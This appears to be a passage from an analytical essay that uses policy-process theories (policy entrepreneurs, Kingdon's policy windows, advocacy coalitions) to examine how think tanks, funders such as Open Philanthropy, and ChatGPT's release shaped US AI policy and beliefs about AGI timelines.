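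A policy entrepreneur may need to keep a proposal ready for years before a policy window opens. Arnold (2021), in *A threat-centered theory of policy entrepreneurship*, asks what makes people take on such work. She studied New York State, where hundreds of local governments passed measures for or against fracking between 2008 and 2012, and, as her title indicates, her explanation centres on threat. If that carries over to AI, people who expect AGI soon and fear it should be unusually willing to spend years on advocacy. Sceptics have much less reason to campaign against a belief they consider silly until it leads to a policy that threatens them.

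### Entrepreneurs, lobbyists and experts

A lobbyist represents a client and is supposed to argue for whatever the client wants. A policy entrepreneur has a cause and stakes something personal on it. Unlike either, members of an epistemic community are supposed to drop out of the debate if the evidence contradicts their views.

Entrepreneurs and experts also use evidence differently. Mintrom describes collecting evidence as building a rigorous and defensible body of data "to support a given position". Entrepreneurs who do this start with the position, whereas Haas's experts are supposed to reach theirs from what they know. A good entrepreneur who found a gap in the evidence would look for new data to fill it, which can be good research but can also be a way to avoid ever giving up the position.

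One person can have all three of these roles. A climate scientist might belong to an expert community, spend ten years promoting a particular treaty, and take a fee from a solar company to argue for the treaty in Congress. Organisations can combine the roles too. The Center for AI Safety gathered experts' signatures for its 2023 statement on extinction risk, publicised the result, and registered its first federal lobbyist the same year, according to Matsakis's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023).

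### From CSET to the White House

Jason Matheny fits Kingdon's description better than almost anyone else in this story. He had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked at the National Security Commission on AI, and been the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019. From March 2021 to June 2022 he held several senior posts in the Biden White House, overseeing policy on technology and national security.

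While there, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who was running CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the arrangement using records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Tarun Chhabra also moved from CSET to the White House, as a technology adviser.

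The jobs, dates and payments are well documented, but the evidence that Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan influenced the chip controls of October 2022 is press reporting. *WIRED* counted all three among the people behind the policy, and Semafor called Buchanan one of its main architects. These reports are decent evidence that the three men helped to make the policy, but they don't show that the men did so because they thought AGI was near.

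Research on school-choice campaigners, cited by Mintrom, helps explain why the placements mattered. Contacts in other jurisdictions helped those campaigners get an idea considered, but they needed contacts in and around their own government to get it adopted. CSET's researchers could publish on chips from Georgetown, but those who moved to the White House could draft policy and find out which departments objected.

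Buchanan is also the clearest case of someone promoting the belief itself that AGI is near, but he is mostly known to have done so after leaving office, as in his interview with Ezra Klein. Nothing comparable is on record from his first years in government. He may have said the same things privately in 2022, or he may have changed his view while in government.

### Schmidt's commission and RAND's licensing plan

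Eric Schmidt had money, standing in the technology industry and, as chairman of the National Security Commission on AI, an official position. In its 2021 report, the commission called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The government restricted exports of chipmaking equipment 19 months later. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of a fivefold rise.

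The commission was temporary, and Schmidt carried on its work through a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Transformer lists it with CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China. Schmidt was plainly a policy entrepreneur for the idea of a technological contest with China, but calling him one for short AGI timelines would be an exaggeration, because his commission's report was cautious about more general AI.

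After leaving the White House, Matheny became chief executive of RAND, the research organisation whose strategists had helped develop arms control sixty years earlier. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him in the administration, also worked at RAND. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups, saying he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the plan off the public internet and stressed that it was not a RAND report. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported the email, and RAND confirmed what it said.

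The licensing plan had early support. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework, and Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, especially from biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Although Alstott had a finished proposal and contacts in both parties, licensing did not become law, and by 2026 federal testing of frontier models still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation.

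RAND's ideas also spread less formally. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a strategy in which allied democracies would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips, and he credited it to a RAND draft.

### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Most of the advocacy described so far concerned chips, China or catastrophe, but Leopold Aschenbrenner focused on when AGI would arrive. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness", which argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the US government would end up running its own AGI project. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party would also recognize the importance of AGI and that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

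Aschenbrenner framed his technical forecast skilfully, whether or not it is right. He presented it as a risk of losing a decisive military technology to China, which people who work on defence policy already considered their problem, even if they had no opinion about neural networks.

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. The timing is the only evidence here that the essay influenced the recommendation. The essay was widely read, and some commissioners or their staff may well have read it, but Michael Kuiken, who proposed the recommendation, gave other reasons for it. Establishing influence would require evidence such as an early draft that cited Aschenbrenner, or a commissioner who said the essay had changed their mind.

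Shortly after publishing Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund of the same name. According to Transformer, it now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Critics can reasonably say that he profits if people believe him, though investing in line with a forecast is better evidence of sincerity than only writing about it. The fund is still weak evidence of his views on 2027, because shares in chipmakers and power companies can do well if everyone keeps building data centres, even if AGI takes another twenty years.

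### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

Much of the money behind these networks came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Matsakis. Politico reported these grants:

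| Recipient | Amount | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| CSET | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| First Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND, for AI risk | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

The two grants to CSET made up almost all of its funding at the time. Matheny had discretion over how to spend both RAND grants.

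The smallest grant attracted the most criticism. It paid for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022 to place technology specialists in government. By October 2023 Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Current and former fellows were also working at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two important congressional committees.

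A list of placements can overstate a network's power. Senator Todd Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and, his office said, had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow, whom it later hired permanently, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law to support American chipmaking and research. But two fellows attended the closed forum in September 2023 at which senators met technology executives and AI researchers, and Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation.

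Other policy entrepreneurs arrived after ChatGPT's release, with different backers. According to Matsakis, Eric Gastfriend, the co-founder of a telehealth company, was funding his new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, entirely by himself. Daniel Colson's Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute started in August 2023 with anonymous donations from people in technology and finance, and within about two months it said it had met with two dozen lawmakers. Colson said the group was mainly interested in superintelligence, and asked what would happen if somebody took GPT-4 and scaled it up by a billion. Both men had been active in effective altruism, so their groups brought more advocates but few new points of view.

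### Whether donors skewed the debate

Critics on the left and right made similar charges. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that attention to speculative dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench the few companies that could afford to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Moskovitz and his foundation had financial ties. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress tends to give a technology one burst of attention, so whoever sets the subject can use up the only chance to act. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to federal agencies that large AI companies were shaping Biden's policy from the inside, and named Moskovitz.

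Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied that money motivated the foundation, and argued that strict rules for the most advanced models would mainly burden the richest companies. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. But according to a 2022 programme document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though candidates did not need to share any particular worldview. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

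The timing makes it hard to argue that Open Philanthropy did all this to benefit Anthropic. CSET received its first grant in 2019, about two years before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's letter urging the Trump administration to keep the chip controls came in 2025, more than two years after officials had written them. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, when people in this network were promoting it, because it looked like "picking winners". A similar claim about OpenAI is harder to dismiss, since the foundation granted it $30 million in 2017 and its CEO, Sam Altman, did call for licensing.

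The better defence is that donors usually support people who already agree with them. Matheny was studying existential risk before anyone gave him a research centre to run, so the grant probably didn't give him his opinions. But the more serious charge is that donors influence whose opinions officials hear. Suppose ten people who know AI equally well hold ten different views, and a donor pays for one of them to spend a year with a Senate committee. The donor hasn't changed anyone's mind, but the committee now hears that person's view every day and the other nine occasionally. The Washington Examiner gives the same defence and then concedes this point.

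How much that matters depends on who would otherwise have advised congressional offices. Supporters and critics agreed that Congress had very few staff who understood the technology. If offices would otherwise have relied on a company's lobbyist, the Horizon programme may have made them more independent, but Raji's complaint is stronger if its fellows took the place of experts on facial recognition or labour markets.

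The network's money clearly helped put catastrophe on the agenda, but there is less reason to think it convinced officials that AGI was close. In 2023 both critics and supporters called the network's subject "long-term" risk. A Senate aide who heard that phrase would not naturally conclude that AGI was three years away, and might well conclude the opposite. Policy circles were still often dismissive of the idea that AGI was close when Helen Toner of CSET testified in September 2024.

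### An experiment on state legislators

Case studies can't easily separate the effect of an entrepreneur's work from the effects of everything else happening at the time. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, avoided this problem by running a field experiment. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment for general readers.

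In late 2021 they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, nearly every one in the country. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control group got only basic background on the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the email stressed competition or ethics. They recorded who clicked on the links, and who registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December.

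The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with the control emails. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 legislators had engaged with the control email, 128 would have engaged with expert information and 134 with a story. The researchers treat the two approaches as equally effective, which is surprising in a field where many people say that officials need more technical expertise.

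The ethical and economic messages also did equally well, regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, as did legislators in states with less experience of AI policy. Policy entrepreneurs therefore have a harder time reaching the legislatures with the fewest resources, which may need the information most.

The experiment measured engagement, and clicking on a story doesn't show that a legislator believes it. A legislator who thought the subject was overblown might open the story about China out of curiosity. Nobody asked the legislators when they expected AGI, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT. The stories and the expert information also came from the same think tank, so the result doesn't show that a story from an unknown sender would do as well as an expert's briefing. Still, it suggests that an entrepreneur with a vivid story about China could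 get at least as much initial attention as one with a careful account of scaling trends.

### Advocates who have read the theory

Some people working on AI policy now use this body of theory as a practical guide. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organisation, runs an AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship. More than 3,700 people applied in 2026, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The fellowship's stated purpose is to produce detailed proposals that government can act on, not only to identify problems.

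One fellow's memo on Executive Order 14409 illustrates this. The order lets developers voluntarily submit powerful models for government examination before release. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified tests and makes the final decision about which models meet them. The memo proposes that research centres already under contract to the Defense Department do the testing, names four candidates, and estimates the first-year cost at $30 million to $75 million. An official could use most of this the same week, and none of it requires a view about when AGI will arrive.

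Career advice also draws on these ideas. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that grew out of effective altruism, tells readers to prepare for policy windows by building expertise and contacts before an issue becomes popular, as specialists in biosecurity had done before Covid-19. It suggests that readers who think the most important decisions will come within three to five years consider shorter degrees, jobs as congressional staff, and fellowships such as Horizon that get them "in the room" quickly. The belief that AGI is near can therefore change who applies to work in Washington, and when, before any official shares that belief.

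In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm cites Kingdon and argues that AI safety advocates have plenty of proposals but lack the relationships to get them heard in a crisis. The post's examples include the 2008 bank rescue, which grew from a three-page plan the Treasury had drafted months earlier. Gabsherm acknowledges that in all the examples, the successful proposals came through relationships inside government. That is more encouraging for people who, like Matheny, can move into government than for advocates who stay outside.

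### Counting the failures

The theory's main weakness is that scholars usually identify policy entrepreneurs after they succeed. Researchers start with a new policy, look for energetic people involved in it, and find that they were tenacious, well connected and good at framing. They seldom study people with the same qualities whose proposals failed. *Finding, distinguishing, and understanding overlooked policy entrepreneurs* (2023) makes the related criticism that scholars have spent decades arguing that these people matter, but have put much less effort into how to identify them. To address this, the study searched local news about gas drilling disputes in Pennsylvania for candidates and then surveyed them.

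Another study, of fracking disputes in New York, found that entrepreneurs on both sides did better with more allies. Opponents of fracking also did better when they had more connections and acted as bridges to newcomers, while supporters did better when they had strong links to the main decision makers. A study of only the winners in one town could easily have mistaken one side's approach for a general rule.

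The AI case has enough failures for a rough comparison of this kind. Matheny and people close to him promoted both chip controls and licensing, with many of the same contacts, but only the chip controls became policy. Their skill and access can't explain the difference, because they had those both times. The obvious difference is that chip controls also appealed to officials who worried about China's military and had never thought about AGI, while licensing would have put a new burden on American companies. It also helped that the Commerce Department could write export rules without waiting for Congress to pass a bill.

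A fair test would start with a list of people trying to change policy, drawn up before anyone knew who would succeed. The list would include sceptics of short timelines and advocates for other AI issues. Researchers would record what each person spent and whom they met, and would decide in advance what counted as success. The FAS fellowship could supply part of the list. Researchers could follow its fellows and the applicants who narrowly missed selection, and count how many of each group's proposals an agency or committee took up over the next few years.

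To test whether fellows and advisers influence when officials expect AGI, researchers would have to ask officials for their probabilities of AGI within three, ten and thirty years, then ask again after some of them had spent time with a fellow or adviser and others had not. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether an official who expected AGI sooner after a briefing had been swayed by the briefing or by something else, such as trying the latest model.

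## Policy windows and the effect of ChatGPT

A new AI model can reach far more officials at once than any adviser can, and such sudden events play a large part in policy change in Kingdon's framework. Kingdon asked why people in and around government attend to some subjects at a given moment and not to others. He borrowed from the "garbage can" theory of organisations, in which problems, solutions and people circulate more or less independently, and a decision depends on which of them happen to meet. In his account, officials don't necessarily notice a problem and then look for the best solution, because the solution often existed before the problem.

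### How a window opens and closes

Officials put up with most bad conditions. In Kingdon's problem stream, a condition becomes a problem once officials think government should do something about it. Indicators, such as a rising death rate, and complaints about an existing programme can persuade them, but a focusing event does so faster. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) cites Birkland and Warnement's strict definition, under which a focusing event is sudden, fairly uncommon, usually harmful and limited to a particular place. A bridge collapse clearly fits this definition.

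In the policy stream, specialists such as academics, agency officials, congressional staff and think tank researchers propose, combine and criticise ideas, often for years before anyone in power wants one. Kingdon called this the "primeval soup", and most ideas die in it. An idea usually survives only if it looks workable and affordable and doesn't offend the values of the people who would have to approve it. Repetition helps, because an idea that sounds extreme at first can sound ordinary once people have heard it several times.

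The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office.

A window can open in the problem stream or the politics stream. After a bridge collapses, policymakers may start listening to engineers who have spent ten years asking for inspection money. After an election, new officials look for problems that would justify what they already want to do. Either way, a policy entrepreneur has to join the streams quickly. Cairney and Jones compared entrepreneurs to "surfers waiting for the big wave", a line that Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) quote with approval in *Who Is a Stream?*.

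Policy windows close for fairly ordinary reasons. Officials pass a measure and feel they have dealt with the problem, or they fail to pass one and don't want to spend more effort on it. The event that opened the window drops out of the news, or a sympathetic official changes jobs. Sometimes nobody has a usable proposal ready, and the window closes before someone writes one.

### Who drives each stream

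Mukherjee and Howlett complain that Kingdon describes how streams flow and meet but leaves unclear who acts in them, including who defines a problem in one way and not another. They suggest that a different kind of group drives each stream. Epistemic communities define problems, and advocacy coalitions fight over which problems and solutions government adopts. They assign the policy stream to a less familiar group, the instrument constituency, whose members are loyal to a particular policy tool. Voss and Simons developed that idea from studies of emissions trading, whose supporters came from universities, consultancies, business and government. These supporters could disagree about the problem as long as they agreed about the tool.

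On this view, the influence of Haas's experts only has to explain how officials came to see the problem, not the whole change of policy. The last column of the table below applies the scheme to AI, which Mukherjee and Howlett did not do.

| Stream | What it contains | Main group | AI in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Conditions that officials think they should act on | Epistemic communities | ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it |
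| Policy | Proposals | Instrument constituencies | Computing thresholds, licensing, model testing |
| Politics | Public mood, interest groups, who holds office | Advocacy coalitions | An interested White House and a few active senators |

Computing thresholds fit the idea of an instrument constituency well, because someone worried about biological weapons and someone worried about losing control of AI can both support a rule that applies to very large training runs. Piross warns that a constituency can "oversupply" its favourite tool, because experts who are busy improving it pay less attention to alternatives.

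The division of labour was less clear in Washington. Jason Matheny of RAND both described the problem to Congress and proposed a solution, and so did the heads of AI companies. Mukherjee and Howlett allow for overlap and say its extent is a question for research. But if the same few people drive all three streams, it is harder to see what the scheme adds.

### The problems government recognised before ChatGPT

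Schiff's study shows what federal agencies thought the problems of AI were before the window opened. He started with 66 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the government had listed as key to its AI strategy, then removed a duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. The remaining 63 ran to about 2,300 pages. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs according to the problems, solutions, events and indicators they mentioned, and calculated each item's share within each document so that a few very long reports wouldn't dominate the results.

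The most common problem was the need to realise AI's benefits, which is unusual because the harm is missing out. The four most common problems, all traditional economic or security concerns, made up 44% of the total. Five social and ethical problems, including bias, inequality and human rights, made up about 16%. Only 10 documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster involving AI, although journalists had reported wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes. Public warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared.

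None of Schiff's sixteen problem categories concerns AGI or when it might arrive. He kept only problems that came up more than once per document on average, so a few documents may have mentioned AGI in passing. He also did all the labelling himself, and his sample left out congressional hearings and private meetings. Even so, if agencies had thought they needed to prepare for AGI, that should have shown up in 2,300 pages of strategy.

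He also tried to explain why agencies wrote so much about ethics but proposed so little. He suggested that strict, precautionary regulation probably went beyond what American policymakers would tolerate, and that standards, reporting and risk assessment were easier to accept because they could serve commercial as well as ethical aims. The journal accepted his article on 8 December 2022, eight days after ChatGPT came out, so he can't have based this explanation on what happened next.

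### ChatGPT and the proposals already in circulation

ChatGPT's release meets only half of the strict definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, but it was not a disaster and had no particular location. Officials more or less know what the problem is when a bridge collapses, whereas the problem with ChatGPT was open to interpretation, and people had very different worries about it. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, mentions cheating students, a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented cases, mass job losses and human extinction.

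That gave people who frame problems unusual freedom. Knaggård calls them "problem brokers", a term Mukherjee and Howlett discuss. They promote a way of seeing a problem and need not propose any policy. The 2023 statement on extinction risk was almost pure problem brokering, since it proposed no remedy.

Some of the remedies proposed after ChatGPT's release predated it. On 29 September 2022, two months before the release, Jack Clark of Anthropic argued to a Senate committee for public infrastructure to test AI (Clark, 2022, *How testing and experimental infrastructure will let the United States take advantage*). The chip controls also came before ChatGPT, and they treated computing power as something government could measure and restrict. In May 2023 Sam Altman endorsed licensing and independent audits. A researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said this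 was consistent with other expert assessments (CNAS, 2023). Two months later Yoshua Bengio asked senators for licences, and Dario Amodei asked for compulsory safety tests before release.

The White House science office was also looking for ideas that summer, and asked the public whether registration, certification or licensing in other industries offered lessons for overseeing AI. By July 2023 there was activity in all three of Kingdon's streams (problems, policies and politics). Joining them was easier because the president could issue an order without waiting for Congress.

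### How the reporting threshold reached the executive order

The rule about reporting large training runs is the easiest to trace through documents. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) told senators on 8 March that commercial companies were driving the technology, often outside the government's national security frameworks. He also said that it was moving faster than policy and that most of the people able to assess it worked in the private sector. Once an official accepts that description, making companies tell the government what they are building is an obvious first step.

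In a statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Matheny proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that he also took the reporting idea to that committee on 22 June. This time he suggested that it cover clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips and training runs of more than 10^26 operations. He also wanted risk assessments before training and adversarial tests before release.

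Others were making related proposals by then. In its July reply to the White House science office, CNAS recommended tracking data centres that could train frontier models and requiring checks on customers who used large amounts of computing power. In September Matheny's colleague Jeff Alstott recommended six actions to a Senate panel, the first of which was a requirement on large computing clusters. RAND, which published his testimony, described it as building on Matheny's.

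The executive order of 30 October used the Defense Production Act, and its general threshold was the same 10^26 operations.

The White House and RAND could both have taken the figure from researchers or companies, so the match doesn't prove that the White House copied RAND. But in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly said, days before the signing, that RAND helped with the drafting. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which summarises reporting by Politico, gives RAND a larger part. Cruz was attacking the order, which he thought would discourage innovation, so his phrase "outsized role" should be treated with caution, but RAND's milder account also places it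 in the drafting process.

The proposal suited the moment because companies already knew how much computing power they used and could easily report it, and the president could use an existing law to require them to. Supporters of licensing, by contrast, wanted Congress to pass legislation.

Using an old emergency power also made the rule easy to remove. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, written while the order was in force, warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting duty or that courts might strike it down. When President Trump revoked the order after fifteen months, no model had crossed the threshold, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The site puts GPT-5, a much later model, at an estimated 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold. Developers can improve a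 model without a record-sized training run, and a rule based only on the size of the run will miss those improvements. This looks like a case of the oversupply that Piross describes.

### Companies, Britain and public attention

Safety advocates may not have gained the most from ChatGPT. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, use Kingdon's framework to argue that generative AI was a focusing event that sped up the concentration of power in the largest technology companies. In a research poster on the same project, Khanal and colleagues list how the companies act in each stream:

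- They shape how people see problems by hiring leading researchers, funding academic work and sponsoring journalism.
- They own digital infrastructure, so policies that rely on it look cheap and technically feasible.
- They pay lobbyists, finance political actors, and exchange staff with government.

Kingdon assumed that the streams were largely independent, but a group that is powerful in all three undermines that assumption. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh call companies with such power "super policy entrepreneurs" in their follow-up paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026). They had expected to find more clashes between the companies and governments than they did, according to the National University of Singapore.

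The events of 2023 partly support this. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which drew wide attention, and its chief executive told senators about the dangers and recommended a remedy in the same testimony. But Congress did not adopt the remedy, so a company can be active in every stream and still not get what it asks for. It is also hard to know how much ChatGPT added to these companies' influence, which was already growing.

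Britain is a useful comparison because it has a different political system but was exposed to the same product, ChatGPT. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. By late 2023 it was setting up a public body for AI safety. It also held an international summit, which Ulnicane, in *Governance fix?*, counts among the first international initiatives devoted to generative AI. Similar changes followed ChatGPT's release in London and Washington, so American staff placements can't be the whole explanation, though some of the same people and arguments were influential in both capitals.

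In December 2024, observers could still say that Britain's new Labour government was mostly keeping its predecessor's AI safety commitments. In 2025 the government moved away from AI safety to align with Washington's new priorities, and Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of a summit in Paris, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

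The politics stream includes public opinion, and ChatGPT got the public's attention. It is uncertain whether that attention influences Congress, since an earlier study of 100 policy topics found that Congress's priorities do not follow the general public's. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, got a different result for AI. He compared 4.9 million Twitter messages tagged #AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and used 5,773 *New York Times* articles to measure media attention.

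When public messages rose by one standard deviation (a fairly large weekly rise), Congress sent about one and a half more messages than its usual six or seven, an increase of 22%. Congress's effect on the public was about 2%. The public also led in a second model, which tested whether one group's messages came before another's. When Schiff separated the messages by theme, the public seemed to lead Congress on AI's economic side, but he found no statistically significant effect on ethics or on competition with other countries. Over the same three years, the share of Congress's AI messages that concerned competition rose from almost zero to about a quarter, apparently without prompting from the public.

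People who post about #AI don't represent Americans as a whole, and Schiff notes that his methods can't establish cause. The public and Congress may both have been reacting to the same news. The data also end three years before ChatGPT's release. If the pattern held in 2023, public excitement would have led Congress to discuss AI more often, while other people defined the problem as one of jobs, extinction or China.

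### Attention and beliefs about dates

Kingdon's framework explains why senators held hearings in 2023 on a subject most of them had ignored, and why a reporting rule that Matheny had been proposing for months became policy that October. But it is a theory of how issues get attention and how proposals get adopted. A probability that AGI will arrive by a certain date is not a problem, a proposal or a political condition, though it can make a problem look more urgent.

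Officials mostly didn't mention dates in what they wrote and said while the window was open, which suggests that it didn't bring short AGI timelines into government. Toner still saw a wide gap between AI companies and policymakers almost a year later. One of the most specific forecasts senators heard came from Amodei in July 2023, and it was about a particular danger rather than the arrival of AGI. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him extrapolating to the systems expected in "two to three years", which he thought might help many more people carry out large biological attacks.

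ChatGPT could still have been direct evidence about when AGI would arrive. Suppose an official in 2022 gave a 10% chance to AGI within ten years, and thought a product as good as ChatGPT was three times as likely to appear that year if AGI was that close as if it wasn't. The release should then have raised the official's estimate to 25%. It would not have changed the estimate of an engineer who had been using the model for months and already knew what it could do.

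This example depends entirely on the number three, which Kingdon's framework does not address. Two officials can pay equal attention to the same event, attend the same hearings and support the same order, but draw opposite conclusions about AGI because they disagree about what a good chatbot implies.

The window may have affected beliefs more slowly, by giving people in government a reason to keep following AI. An official whose job is to test frontier models sees each new one and has to form some opinion about how they will develop. No study has yet followed such officials to see whether they came to expect AGI sooner.

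### Windows identified in hindsight

Critics object that analysts tend to identify both policy windows and policy entrepreneurs by working backwards from the outcome. If a proposal passes, analysts conclude that the window was open, and if it fails, they conclude that the window had closed or was never open. When the theory is used this way, no outcome can prove it wrong.

An attempt to define these moments in advance has the same problem. In a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Oliver Guest proposed the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". He thought several groups had moved closer to one after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The definition usefully separates concern from action, and Guest noted that people who see how dangerous AI could be may also see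 how beneficial it could be and decide to go ahead. But the definition is hard to test, because if no extreme measure follows, one can still say that it had been possible.

Defenders of Kingdon can reply that some windows open on a schedule, such as those created by elections, inaugurations, annual budgets and the expiry dates of laws. Although no one in 2023 could be sure who would win the 2024 election, anyone could have known that January 2025 might bring a chance to undo the executive order. The Federation of American Scientists' warning shows that people anticipated this.

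This reply works for windows that open in the politics stream, but nobody could have used a calendar to predict the window that opened with ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For windows that open with an event, researchers would do better to measure attention first, by counting hearings, news stories or messages as Schiff did, and then look at which proposals succeeded.

An open policy window can't explain why the government required reporting but not licensing in 2023. Both proposals were before it in the same months, with some of the same supporters. The difference probably came from what officials thought acceptable and feasible, and Schiff had identified both as constraints beforehand.

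### Too small a window

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, thinks safety advocates tried to achieve too much in this policy window. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the window opened before most of the truly dangerous capabilities existed, so advocates had to seek rules for future systems. Such rules create paperwork immediately, but their benefits come later and are mostly harms that don't occur. By December 2024, California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, had failed and left behind a well-organised opposition, and the federal executive order was in danger. Leicht doubted that two years of work had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

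He also thinks the advocacy made its advocates less credible. Policy organisations usually hedged their warnings, but hedges get lost in short meetings, and some decision makers came away believing that AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent threat than the evidence then justified. When later evidence suggested that current models posed limited biological risks, officials had a reason to discount later warnings.

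Leicht would have preferred advocates to use the window to build, fund and protect institutions such as the AI Safety Institutes, which attracted much less opposition and could have advised government when the next window opened. He was right about the order, which lasted less than two more months, and another window did open, with an order in June 2026 on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models (Brennan Center, 2026). His alternative is harder to assess. Britain built a respected institute, which continued to test models but didn't stop the government from changing course.

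Whether the advocates made a mistake also depends on when they expected AGI. Leicht accepts that anyone who thought 2023 was the only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder. Somebody who expected AGI around 2045 had time to set up an office, earn officials' trust and wait. But somebody who saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 might get at most one more window, so asking for everything at once was a reasonable gamble. Short timelines may therefore have shaped what advocates asked for in 2023, even though few of the officials listening to them expected AGI so soon.

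## Advocacy coalitions and resistance to short timelines

A policy window usually closes within a few years, but a dispute over policy can last for decades. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain these long disputes. They thought other theories paid too little attention to scientific and technical information, which coalitions use to argue with opponents and rally supporters.

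### Coalitions and their beliefs

The framework's basic unit is the policy subsystem, which consists of a subject, a territory, and everyone who actively tries to influence policy on that subject there. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) counts scientists and journalists among these people, as well as officials and lobbyists. Subsystems overlap. The one for AI policy in Washington overlaps with those for exports, jobs and child safety, so a senator can come to it with allies from any of those fields.

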